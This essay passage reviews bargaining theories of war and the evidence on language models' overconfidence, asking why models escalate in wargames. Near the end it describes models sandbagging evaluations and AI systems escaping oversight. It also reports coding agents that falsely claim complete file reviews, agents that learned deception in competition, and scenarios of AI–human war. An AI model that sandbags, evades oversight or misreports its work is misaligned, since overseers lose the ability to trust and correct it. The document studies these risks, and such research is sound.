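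The proof still holds if leaders ignore unwelcome news, which is surprising because such wishful thinking is a popular explanation for war. It can fail if the two sides start with different beliefs that aren't based on any information, such as each nation's faith that its own soldiers are braver. The proof therefore counts against the rational version of the overconfidence view far more than the psychological one.

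Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reply that the argument depends entirely on the hotline. In their model, one state makes a single offer, and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. The state that receives the offer would win 75% of the time if it is strong and 25% if it is weak, and the proposer thinks the two are equally likely. A strong receiver will accept no less than 65, and a weak one no less than 15. If the proposer offers 65, it keeps 35. If it offers 15, it keeps 85 when the receiver is weak and gets a war worth 15 when the receiver is strong, for an average of 50. So it offers 15, and a strong receiver fights. In that case, the proposer puts its own chance of winning at 50% and the receiver puts its own at 75%. Their estimates add up to 125%, even though both reasoned correctly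 from what they knew.

Fey and Ramsay object that in models of this kind, once the receiver refuses, the proposer knows it faces a strong opponent and would rather offer 65, but cannot under the rules of the game. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if the proposer could always prevent war by reopening talks, it would never have to concede anything, and a receiver that preferred war to its present share would be stuck with that share forever. They also show that with more than two possible levels of strength, the proposer can remain optimistic after a refusal.

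Slantchev and Tarar are more convincing about real crises, where no government can impose peace on another that has decided to attack. But their claim that war occurs in the model if and only if both sides are optimistic is weaker than it sounds, because they call the proposer optimistic whenever its beliefs make the low offer worthwhile. With the numbers above, a proposer counts as optimistic even if it thinks the receiver is 70% likely to be strong and gives itself only a 40% chance of winning.

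In a later working paper, *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), Fey and Ramsay modeled disputes in which either side can start a war alone. They found that war can then begin even when both sides expect to do worse by fighting than by settling. In one of their examples, a third of states have a hidden vulnerability. A sound state has a 50% chance of beating another sound state and a 65% chance of beating a vulnerable one, so its average chance of winning is 55%. If war costs 10 and the settlement gives each side 50, a sound state expects only 45 from war.

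But its decision to attack matters only if its rival isn't already attacking. If all sound rivals attack, a rival that holds back must be vulnerable, and a war against a vulnerable rival is worth 55. Sound states therefore attack, and when two of them meet, each gets 40 instead of 50. In the same game, universal peace is equally stable. Estimates of strength are the same in both cases, but each side expects the other to act differently.

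*Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs, 2020) gives another reason why willingness to fight may reveal little about strength. A state may fight because it cares intensely about the issue, even if it expects to lose. Its rival therefore can't infer from this willingness that the state has had good news about its own army, and two rational states can both remain optimistic about their chances. According to Debs, Russian officials in 1914 arguably lacked confidence in victory but preferred war anyway.

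### Why losers look overconfident

If 100 governments each attack with an accurate estimate of a 70% chance of victory, about 30 of them will lose. A historian who studied only the losers would find that all of them had expected to win. The winners would look slightly too cautious. Overconfidence would therefore seem to explain the defeats even though every government's estimate was accurate. Russia's confidence that it would beat Japan in 1904, which most European observers shared, looks foolish partly because Russia lost.

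Estimates recorded before a war remove some of this hindsight, but they have to be private. Debs points out that leaders may publicly predict a quick victory, whatever they believe, to protect their honour and motivate their troops.

Even honest, private estimates can look overconfident when compared with the results of wars, because bargaining determines which disputes become wars. In the example based on Slantchev and Tarar's model, the proposer correctly estimates that it would win 50% of its disputes if it fought them all. But weak opponents accept its offer, so it fights only strong ones and wins 25% of its wars. Comparing its estimates with those results would wrongly suggest that it was overconfident by 25 percentage points.

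### Other reasons for language models to escalate

Language models may escalate because of the texts they were trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the public literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less of it deals with how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. Governments add to the imbalance by overstating their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence works only if adversaries believe the threats. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts are unlikely to become training data. A model trained on this literature could therefore treat a threat as the normal next step in a crisis, however it judged its chances.

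Panda, who studies nuclear policy, and Reddie, who studies wargaming, present this explanation as plausible but uncertain. They do not measure how often strategic texts recommend escalation or test whether different texts would change a model's behaviour. The classic works on deterrence also discuss threats largely as a way to avoid having to act on them. A model that had learned these works well might threaten often but rarely attack, so the explanation fits nuclear threats better than nuclear use.

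The prompt, the written instructions that give a model its role and goals, may also cause escalation. In the dispute over a province that opened this discussion, the state attacked only if it put its chance of winning above 60%. If the prompt doubles the value of both the province and the neighbour's offer but leaves the losses from war unchanged, the threshold falls to 45%, just as it would if those losses were halved. A state that correctly estimates a 50% chance of winning now attacks.

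Models also attack in games where there is no strength to misjudge. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play a game in which two agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. The prompt ranked attacking an idle opponent as the best outcome, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while idle. In any single round, attacking was therefore better whatever the other agent did. Any attack ended the game, and 65% of 80 games ended that way, almost always in the first round. When the agents could exchange messages, the share fell to 42.5%.

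These results show that models can start wars without overestimating their strength. Chupilkin kept the same basic ranking of outcomes throughout, so the results don't show that this ranking caused the wars. The models may also have recognised a textbook game and copied the textbook's answer, which would be a version of the training-text explanation.

A simulation's scoring rules may also cause escalation by giving a losing side no reason to surrender. Suppose a side that is about to be defeated has a 10% chance of winning if it launches a nuclear strike. If the rules score every defeat as zero, the strike is worth 10% of a victory on average, so an agent that maximizes its score will strike. The same agent, with the same accurate estimate of its chances, would surrender if a negotiated defeat were worth 20% of a victory.

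This resembles a third cause of war that Fearon considers, in which two sides fight over something they can't divide, such as a throne. He doubts that it explains many real wars, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. But the designer of a simulation can remove every such compromise, perhaps without meaning to.

If overconfidence causes escalation, making a model's estimate of its chances more accurate should reduce escalation when nothing else changes. The other explanations predict that changing some other factor will change escalation even when the estimate stays the same.

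| Suspected cause | Changes that should reduce escalation without changing the estimate |
|---|---|
| Hidden resolve | Each side can verify what war would cost the other |
| Commitment problem | A referee enforces agreements, or the balance of power stops shifting |
| Training texts | The prompt describes the same choices in non-military language, or the model trains on more writing about restraint |
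| Goals and stakes in the prompt | The prompt makes victory less valuable relative to the cost of fighting |
| No acceptable way to lose | A settlement leaves the loser with something it values |

A researcher would have to measure the model's estimate of its chances after each of these changes, because some of them could also alter that estimate. For example, a model might estimate its chances differently when the same contest is no longer described as a war.

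### AI systems as parties to a war

Philosophers and AI safety researchers have used the same bargaining theory to ask whether future AI systems might fight people or each other. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein considers AI systems that can do most human work, have goals that conflict with humanity's, and are roughly as powerful as humans. He thinks information failures and commitment problems would be especially likely in such a conflict. The two sides could easily disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and people and AI systems might draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

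The main commitment problem Goldstein discusses is the one in the example of the rising state. If AI systems were quickly becoming more powerful, they could not credibly promise to keep to today's terms, and people might prefer to fight while they still had a good chance of winning. He therefore proposes capping increases in AI capabilities as well as measuring those capabilities better. Better measurement alone would help the two sides agree on their chances, but it could also make the coming shift in power more obvious.

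He also worries about how far such a war would spread. Human enemies can sometimes contain a war by observing an obvious limit that each expects the other to observe, such as sparing cities. AI systems might have no cities, civilians or territory of their own. If so, the two sides would have no obvious matching restraints to adopt, and could fail to limit the war even if both wanted to.

The series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) also examines conflicts between advanced AI systems. In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton covers private information and commitment problems but stresses a danger that would remain even if both were solved. Two systems might each commit to accepting no less than 60% of a prize before learning that the other had done the same. Each would have misjudged what the other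 would demand, even if both knew their own strength exactly. Being able to make firmer commitments could increase this danger.

Clifton adds that some systems might value conflict more, or mind it less. For example, training that rewards an agent for beating others gives it a reason to accept a loss if its rivals lose more. He considers extreme cases unlikely, such as an agent that would rather punish its opponent forever than accept less than it wanted. But milder versions would still narrow the range of possible settlements.

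These arguments are theoretical and concern future systems, not current models. Clifton sees some reason for optimism, because an AI system might let a rival inspect a copy of it and so prove its intentions in a way that no government can. But AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can offer such proof, and until then they might be little better than people at solving informational and commitment problems.

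## The view that accurate self-assessment is no safeguard

An agent that judges its strength perfectly can still attack whenever it would gain more by attacking than by settling. In the earlier dispute over a province, a state that would win half of its wars never attacks if it knows only that average, and always attacks if it puts its chance at 70% every time. If it knows exactly which wars it would win, it attacks in half of the disputes. It gains 70 from each attack and accepts the offer of 30 in the other disputes, so it averages 50, more than in either of the other cases. With perfect self-knowledge, the state therefore attacks half as often as when it is overconfident, but more often than when it knows only its average.

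Some researchers, including Johnson, who blamed overconfidence for the First World War and Vietnam, also argue that it can be the better strategy. If they are right, an agent that stopped being overconfident would lose ground to rivals that remained so.

### How overconfident states take over a simulated map

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, built an agent-based model, a simulation of states that follow simple rules, to see which kinds survive. Fifty states share a grid of 900 provinces. Each state multiplies its resources by a confidence factor, α, when judging its own strength. A state with α = 1 is unbiased, and one with α = 1.5 overestimates its strength by 50%. States see their rivals' real resources, so bluffing cannot work. The median state starts out unbiased.

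Each round has five steps.

1. Every state collects one unit of resources from each of its provinces.
2. It estimates its chance of beating each neighbour and attacks the one it is most likely to beat, as long as that chance is above 50%.
3. It divides its resources among all its wars, including those that others started, giving more to wars against larger states.
4. Chance decides each war, with odds that depend on the real resources the two sides have committed.
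5. The winner takes one province from the loser. Provinces that lose their capital, or contact with it, become new states with the same α.

An unbiased state with 100 units attacks only neighbours that have fewer than 100. With a confidence factor (α) of 1.5, it will attack a neighbour with as many as 150 if it can find no weaker one. Overconfident states took over even though all their extra wars were against stronger states. The median confidence factor at the end was above 1 for every map size, number of states and other setting tested, ranging from 1.05 to 3.09. Extremely overconfident states did badly, though.

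Johnson and colleagues attribute part of this success to a "lottery effect", in which states that attack more often have more chances at a winning streak. Many overreach and disappear, but a few win several wars in a row, and each conquest gives them more resources for the next. Most runs ended with one state ruling the map, so a small chance of a long winning streak mattered more than how the typical overconfident state fared.

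Overconfident states also attack the same target without planning to. Suppose a state with 120 units has two neighbours with 100 each. Unbiased neighbours would leave it alone. If both are overconfident (α = 1.5) and have no weaker target, both attack. Either attack would have been a mistake on its own, but together they have good odds because the victim has only 60 units to send against each attacker.

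The remaining explanation is the attack threshold, the chance of winning that states require before they attack. If the threshold is 70%, an unbiased state passes up wars it would win 60% of the time, while an overconfident one fights them. If the threshold is below 50%, underconfident states have the advantage, because the others start too many wars they are likely to lose.

These results depend on a world where states gain little from peace. In the main runs, the winner lost nothing by fighting, and states could not negotiate or form defensive alliances. In other runs, both sides lost resources by fighting, and the advantage of overconfidence shrank as those losses grew. The researchers do not claim that overconfidence is still an advantage today, and they cite research finding that states have lost most of the wars they started since 1945.

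The unbiased states are also less accurate than the label suggests. They know their own resources, but they ignore the possibility that another state will attack the same victim, and their threshold ignores the value of victory. A state that considered both could make the same profitable attacks without misjudging its strength.

### When the prize is worth more than the fight

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) gives an exact condition, using a simpler model. Two individuals can each claim the same prize, worth *r*. If only one claims it, that one gets it and loses nothing. If both do, each loses *c* and the stronger gets the prize. Each claims the prize if it thinks it is the stronger, but it overestimates or underestimates the other's strength by a fixed amount, with equal probability.

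Suppose individuals misjudge a rival's strength by 10 points in either direction, and one with a strength of 50 meets an unbiased rival with 45. The rival appears to have a strength of either 35 or 55, so an individual that rates itself correctly claims the prize only half the time. One that overrates itself by 10 points always claims it. The extra claims succeed because the individual is in fact stronger, and they bring *r* − *c*/2 on average because the rival contests only half of them.

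The bias is harmful against a rival with 65. When that rival looks like 55, the overconfident individual makes a claim that an unbiased one would not. The rival always claims too, and the overconfident individual loses *c*. If the two kinds of meeting are equally common, overconfidence is beneficial on average when *r* − *c*/2 > *c*, or *r*/*c* > 3/2.

Johnson and Fowler report this threshold. Above it, only an overconfident population is stable. When *r*/*c* is below 1/3, an underconfident population is stable. Between the two, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and an unbiased population can last only if the errors are small. If errors instead follow a bell curve, overconfidence wins when *r*/*c* is above about 0.7 and underconfidence wins below that, so overconfidence can spread even when the prize is worth less than the cost of fighting for it. The less individuals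 know about their rivals, the larger the bias that benefits them.

Johnson and Fowler suggest that high stakes during human evolution made people overconfident. But their model also predicts timidity where stakes are low. *Overconfidence is universal?*, a study of four populations, found that overconfidence varied with the domain, people's knowledge of the task and the incentives.

The individuals in the model need a bias because their rule, to claim whenever they think they are stronger, ignores the value of the prize and the harm a fight would do. Johnson and Fowler show that the biased rule produces the same behaviour as calculating whether the gamble is worth taking. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) criticise such theories for neglecting the difference between biased beliefs and biased outcomes. They argue that only biased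 beliefs can be optimal. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) reply that natural selection may have favoured biased beliefs because they are faster and take less effort than calculation. They compare such beliefs to a smoke alarm, which people set to go off too often because a missed fire is worse than a false alarm.

A language model can write out the correct calculation, so it has less need of the biased rule as a shortcut. But if both lead to the same claims, an agent that replaced the rule with the calculation would judge its strength more accurately and still fight just as often.

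### Whether training could favour overconfidence

Self-play trains an agent by having it compete against copies of itself and reinforcing the strategies that win. Johnson and Fowler say their model covers strategies that spread through learning or imitation as well as through natural selection, but they do not discuss AI, so applying it to self-play training is an inference. The condition on prize and cost would be easy to meet. If training rewards a win and deducts nothing for a failed attempt, the cost *c* is zero and any prize is large enough. The destruction a war would cause matters only if the designer includes it in the score.

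Models trained on questions instead of contests show evidence of a similar effect. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that the kind of grading described earlier, which rewards guessing, worsened models' calibration, and that adding a Brier score to the reward improved it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that different rewards for stated confidence could move models towards overconfidence or underconfidence, and that badly designed ones made models less accurate, especially on hard questions. Developers can therefore counter overconfidence in a way that natural selection cannot, if they choose the reward carefully, although neither study involved an opponent.

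In *Evolving Deception* (2026), six language-model agents bid against rivals in 50 scenarios and revised their strategies after reflecting on the results. Without further guidance, they became more deceptive, even where honest strategies could have worked. Competition can evidently teach such agents habits that nobody asked for, but the experiment did not measure whether they overrated themselves, which is different from deceiving others.

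Self-play reinforces winning moves whatever the agent believes when it makes them, so it may not produce overconfidence in particular. Rewarding guesses may not either, for the same reason. If an agent learned to attack when it was likely to lose but still reported its chances correctly, a developer who checked only its calibration would find nothing wrong.

### The price of timidity

A state that underrates its own strength keeps the peace but may settle for too little. If it has a 50% chance of winning a territory worth 100 and would lose 10 by fighting, whatever the outcome, it should accept no less than 40. If it puts its chance at 30%, it will accept 20, and so may give up 20 that it could have kept.

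A rival that notices a state's timidity may demand more. In the simulation by Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, states without overconfidence fought mostly when stronger neighbours attacked them, and gradually lost their land. Opponents also exploited GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's wargame. Correcting underconfidence can also start a war that the error was preventing. If the neighbour has grown used to offering 20 when the state discovers its real strength, the state will refuse the offer, and they will fight if the neighbour takes the refusal for a bluff.

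Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Tetlock's argument that a state does better to overestimate its rivals' hostility and arm itself than to assume they are harmless and risk an attack. But this argument is about rivals' intentions, and a state can be wary of a neighbour without overrating its own army. The argument also omits the risk that the neighbour will see the new weapons as a threat and escalate in turn.

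The harm done by timidity is a good reason not to train agents to be as cautious as possible. It is a weaker reason to leave overconfidence uncorrected, because an accurate agent avoids both errors. The practical danger is that correcting overconfidence can go too far. A warning like the one that helped the NATO officials would have made the Canadian intelligence unit's calibration worse, because the unit was already underconfident.

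### Agents that choose their fights well

Some harmful plans work only if the agent knows what it can do. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, where one failed step can alert the defenders, so an agent that can predict its failures is more useful to a criminal. The same applies to an AI system that tries to gain resources or escape human oversight when a failed attempt would expose it. In Barkan and colleagues' experiments on coding tasks, every model was overconfident.

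Another example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, perhaps to hide a dangerous ability. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions, thinks it can answer 80, and wants to score 50. It tries to answer 50 of those 80 correctly and gets the rest wrong on purpose. Because it can answer only three quarters of the 80, it scores about 38. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice. They conclude that overconfidence limits some of the risks from misaligned AI for now, but warn that calibration could improve rapidly.

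Poor self-assessment is not a reliable protection against an agent with harmful goals. An overconfident agent still makes the attempt, and a botched cyberattack can do a lot of damage before anyone stops it. Accurate self-assessment also helps an agent with harmless goals, which can decline a task it would get wrong or ask a person for help. How dangerous accurate self-assessment is depends largely on the agent's goals, which better calibration does not change.

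### When better information makes peace more likely

The discussion so far has mostly covered opponents that do not adapt to the agent. In a real dispute, both sides adapt to what the other might know, which can make peace more or less likely.

In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) model a confrontation in which two sides keep escalating until one concedes or a disaster strikes at a level of escalation neither can foresee. The side that concedes gets a payoff of 1, and the other gets 1 plus the value it places on winning. If disaster strikes, both get nothing.

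Suppose each side knows only that prevailing is worth 5 on average. A side that holds out may gain 5 if its rival concedes, but in a disaster it loses the 1 it could keep by conceding. The expected gain and loss are equal when the rival concedes at one fifth of the rate at which disaster arrives. Together the two sides then concede at two fifths of that rate, so the confrontation ends peacefully with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 1), or about 29%. Now suppose the value of prevailing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and each side privately learns its own value. The chance of peace rises to 53%, because a side that learns it has little to gain concedes early. A side with a lot to gain holds out longer, but the confrontation ends as soon as either side concedes.

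Sorokin and Winter prove that better information of this kind always makes peace more likely, and leaves both sides better off on average, if the two start out alike, both learn more, and what each stands to gain does not depend on what the other does. Raising the stakes makes peace less likely. If the two start out alike but only one learns a little more, peace still becomes more likely, though by about half as much. If they start out different, even a small improvement in one side's information can make disaster more likely.

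The theorem is about knowing what victory is worth, not how likely it is. A side can learn that a territory is worthless to it without learning anything about its rival. But whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's, and the theorem does not cover values linked in this way.

*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) does consider military strength. In its model, one state makes a single offer, and the other can first spend resources to find out privately how strong it is. In the earlier example based on Slantchev and Tarar's model, the receiver knew whether it was strong or weak, the proposer offered only 15, and a strong receiver fought. If the receiver doesn't know which it is, it expects 40 from war, so the proposer offers 40 and gets peace. But the receiver now has a reason to investigate, because it can refuse the 40 and fight a war worth 65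 if it turns out to be strong, and take the 40 if it is weak. Once the proposer knows that the receiver has investigated, it goes back to offering 15. The receiver's accurate self-assessment then leads to war half the time, whereas peace was certain when neither side knew the receiver's strength.

In the same example, learning can also prevent a war. If the proposer assumes that the receiver has investigated and offers 15, a receiver that hasn't will refuse because it expects 40 from fighting, while one that has discovered its weakness will accept. Gibilisco and colleagues find that war is most likely when learning takes a moderate amount of resources, because the proposer then can't be sure whether the receiver knows its own strength. When learning takes so many resources that no one investigates, peace is certain.

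The historical evidence is more encouraging, but it mostly concerns what states know about each other. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found fewer disputes with heavy casualties when one state had reconnaissance satellites, and fewer still when both did. *A Spy in the Fold*, a dissertation analysing the American president's daily intelligence briefings from 1961 to 1973, links high-grade intelligence to a fall of 7.5 to 14 percentage points in the likelihood of a crisis. Gibilisco and colleagues caution against treating such correlations as causal, because states choose when to gather information and may do so when war is already more or less likely.

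States that are able to learn may still not share what they know. Lindsey (2016) argues in a dissertation on intelligence and diplomacy that states often fail to disclose information about themselves or to gather it about their opponents. An AI agent that judged its own strength perfectly but didn't disclose that judgment would leave its opponent as uncertain as before.

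## Can models predict their own success on tasks?

Overconfidence can explain why language models escalate only if the models are overconfident. Researchers have checked this mostly on tasks without an opponent, such as repairing software, where an automatic test can show whether the model succeeded. Models overestimated their chances in nearly all of these studies, though by very different amounts. Some of the newest models seem to underrate themselves in other ways.

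### Estimates made before the work

In October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues published three models' estimates of their own success on 189 command-line tasks, made after reading only the task descriptions. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models that anyone can download, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier of two sets of tasks and by 15 on the harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a consumer device, overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points.

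The small model's predictions were no higher than those of the large model, GLM-5.2. On the easier tasks, the small model predicted about 80% success and achieved 42%, while GLM-5.2 predicted about 86% and achieved 73%. If models misjudged themselves in the same way in a conflict, the weaker side would tend to overestimate its chances more.

More capable models don't always judge themselves more accurately, however. In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked older models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. They switched off the models' private reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't. More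 capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) studied agents that had to find and run specialist scientific models, for example to predict how RNA molecules fold. On average, the agents predicted higher scores than they got. Giving them full instructions for the task sharply reduced the error, but letting them reason before acting made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 5 was better calibrated than a Qwen model of roughly similar ability.

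On one of their tasks, an astronomy quiz, the agents made the opposite mistake and underestimated themselves relative to a specialist model. The language models behind the agents could answer about 97% of the questions correctly on their own, and the specialist only 67%. The agents still used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged about 69%. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents may have assumed a specialist must be better, or may never have tested their own answers.

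Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *From Knowing to Acting*. They asked models which tools they would need for 398 tasks that need none, such as translation. GPT-5 correctly named no tools for 94% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 for 68%, but Qwen3-Max for only 13%. This is weaker evidence of underconfidence than a low stated probability, since a model might name a tool merely because it is available.

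The newest models also appear to underestimate their general ability. In quick experiments for *LLMs don't know who they are* (published 5 December 2026), Variengien asked models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2, among the strongest public models, and Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smallest tier, gave similar estimates. The estimates barely changed when the models could search the web and run tests on themselves.

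A model could underrate its general ability and still be too confident about a particular task. For example, it might assume it is an older, weaker model but also overlook requirements that will make its software repair fail. Students in Moore and Healy's study made both errors on hard quizzes, overestimating their own scores but believing they had done worse than others. So evidence that a model overrates itself on difficult tasks doesn't show that it would overrate its chances against an opponent.

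### Estimates made during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents predict the result better as they see more of the problem. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software repairs that change 107 lines of code on average. One copy of each model did the work, and separate copies estimated the chance that it would succeed. Before the work, the estimating copies could read only the existing code. They read the record so far at three points during the work and reviewed the finished repair at the end. In a further test, Kaddour and colleagues told the copies reviewing the finished repair to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

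| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

These models are no longer the newest, but the results show how much an estimate can depend on when and how a researcher asks for it. Claude Opus 4.5 was overconfident before and after the work but underconfident three quarters of the way through, when it estimated a 17% success rate and the real rate was 27%. Its estimates fell during 97% of the tasks, but this didn't help it identify failures, because they fell slightly more on tasks where it succeeded (46 points) than on tasks where it failed (38 points). The wording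 may partly explain the lower estimates, because the prompt used during the work asked about signs of confusion.

Seeing the finished repair did not help much either. All three models told successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the problem. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because it might get the exact name of a setting wrong. After seeing a tidy-looking repair, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the repair failed. All three models had worse Brier scores, both before and after the work, than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

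In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models about 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software repairs, and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every action. This time, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made their estimates more informative. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps they were worse at telling the two apart than at the start. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than those that didn't.

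The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Barkan and colleagues questioned the model that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate copy that was given the record. A model may judge an approach more critically when it didn't choose that approach itself, but this is only a guess because the models and tasks also differed.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a November study of eight models acting in physical or simulated surroundings, separates two parts of an estimate of success: how much of the task a model has already completed and how much it will have completed by the end. In the later stages, the models overestimated what they had already completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. They lowered their forecasts of the final result as they went, but the forecasts were still too high when the task was over. A military planner could similarly overestimate both the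 ground already taken and what the rest of the campaign will achieve.

An agent's final report can be even less reliable than its estimates. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked coding agents built on twelve models to review sets of files. The agents left some files unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file. These reports may not be mistakes about ability, since an agent may have a record of the files it skipped and still report that it read them all.

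### When a prompt to look for bugs adds information

Kaddour and colleagues' instruction to look for bugs made all three models less overconfident. An instruction like this could lower all of a model's estimates equally, or lower them more for the tasks it will fail, and only the second would help an agent decide which contests to enter. Suppose an agent will win one contest and lose another, but gives itself an 80% chance in each, and it enters any contest where its estimate is above 60%. If a warning lowers both estimates to 65%, the agent is less overconfident but still enters both. If the warning lowers the estimate to 75% for the contest it would win and 50% for the one it would lose, the agent enters only the contest it would win.

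The prompt just made GPT-5.2-Codex more pessimistic overall, lowering its estimates by 12 points on failed repairs and 11 points on successful ones. Kaddour and colleagues corrected its average error better by fitting a simple formula to its past estimates and results, which reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But because the model is weak at distinguishing repairs that succeed from those that fail, the formula would place most of the corrected estimates near the overall success rate of 35%, leaving little reason to choose one task over another.

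The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed repairs than for successful ones. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 18 points for failed repairs and 5 for successful ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8, but neither model's difference was statistically significant. The prompt to look for bugs can help distinguish failed repairs when it leads the reviewer to a real flaw. In one case, an ordinary review gave a one-line repair an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs traced what happened to the data afterwards, found that another part of the program would still leave it out, and gave the repair, which had in fact failed, a 25% chance. Searching for bugs took nearly twice as many steps as an ordinary review.

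Telling an agent to check its own work may help less than letting it compare its answers with correct ones. Wiedmann and colleagues found that telling agents not to submit an answer until they had verified it barely changed what they did, and about three quarters of runs checked only the answer's format. When the agents had a tool that scored their answers against the correct ones, their calibration error fell sharply. A state deciding whether to attack has no such tool, although wargames and small skirmishes can provide some of the same feedback.

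### Predicting other aspects of their own behaviour

An agent's chance of success also depends on how it reacts to events, including an opponent's attempts to mislead it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered a maths problem correctly, and both predicted that adding a short misleading statement would not change their answers. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered wrongly in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten.

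Models can score well on such questions without any insight into their own behaviour. If a model's answer changes after only 5% of edits, it will be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared each model with a dummy predictor based only on how often each kind of behaviour occurs. The models generally did better than the dummy but were far from perfect, and the most capable models weren't always the best at predicting themselves. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, predicted a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use at least one of a list of common functions, but only one of its five solutions did.

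### How people compare

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people judged their own accuracy much better than older models did. The experiment used newly generated yes-or-no questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. People recruited online expected to answer 70% correctly and got 66%. The five models overestimated their accuracy by between 20 points (o1) and 60 points (GPT-3.5), even though GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the people.

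The difference between people and models was mostly in the answers they were unsure about. When people were completely sure, they were right 81% of the time, similar to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. But a 10-point drop in confidence came with a drop in accuracy of about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1, compared with only about 5 points for people. When people gave themselves a 50% chance of being right, they were right slightly more than half the time.

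People aren't a better standard in general. The NATO officials in Friedman's surveys were much more overconfident, and Barkan and colleagues cite a study in which models judged their answers to trivia and picture questions about as well as people did, or better. People can also be poor judges of work they do with an AI agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), programmers using a coding agent rated their confidence in the finished work 4.30 out of 5 when they had dealt with a hidden defect and 4.12 when they had missed it.

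Sun and colleagues also found that seeing a model's answer made people 5.6 to 7 points more accurate but raised their confidence by even more, at least doubling their overconfidence. An official who consults a model before a crisis decision might therefore be better informed but also more likely to overrate the chosen policy.

Moore and Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence: overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. Moore has since run an experiment that measures all three on the same task, which could settle more of this question. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, people and models guessed other people's survey answers, then estimated their own and others' performance.

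### Why models overrate themselves

Models' overconfidence can't come entirely from copying human judgment, because the people in Sun and colleagues' experiment were only slightly overconfident on questions where the models were far too sure. But the text that models train on may make people seem more confident than they are. People who don't know the answer to a question usually write nothing, so the text contains far more confident answers than admissions of ignorance.

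Later stages of training may also help explain models' overconfidence. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, blame training that rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance, as described earlier. Raters who prefer answers that sound sure could add to the problem through the reward model, a second model that learns from their ratings to score the first model's answers. The reward model might then score the same wrong answer higher with "I am 95% sure" than with "I am 50% sure". Leng and colleagues (2025) try to solve this by calibrating the reward in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, which Barkan and colleagues cite.

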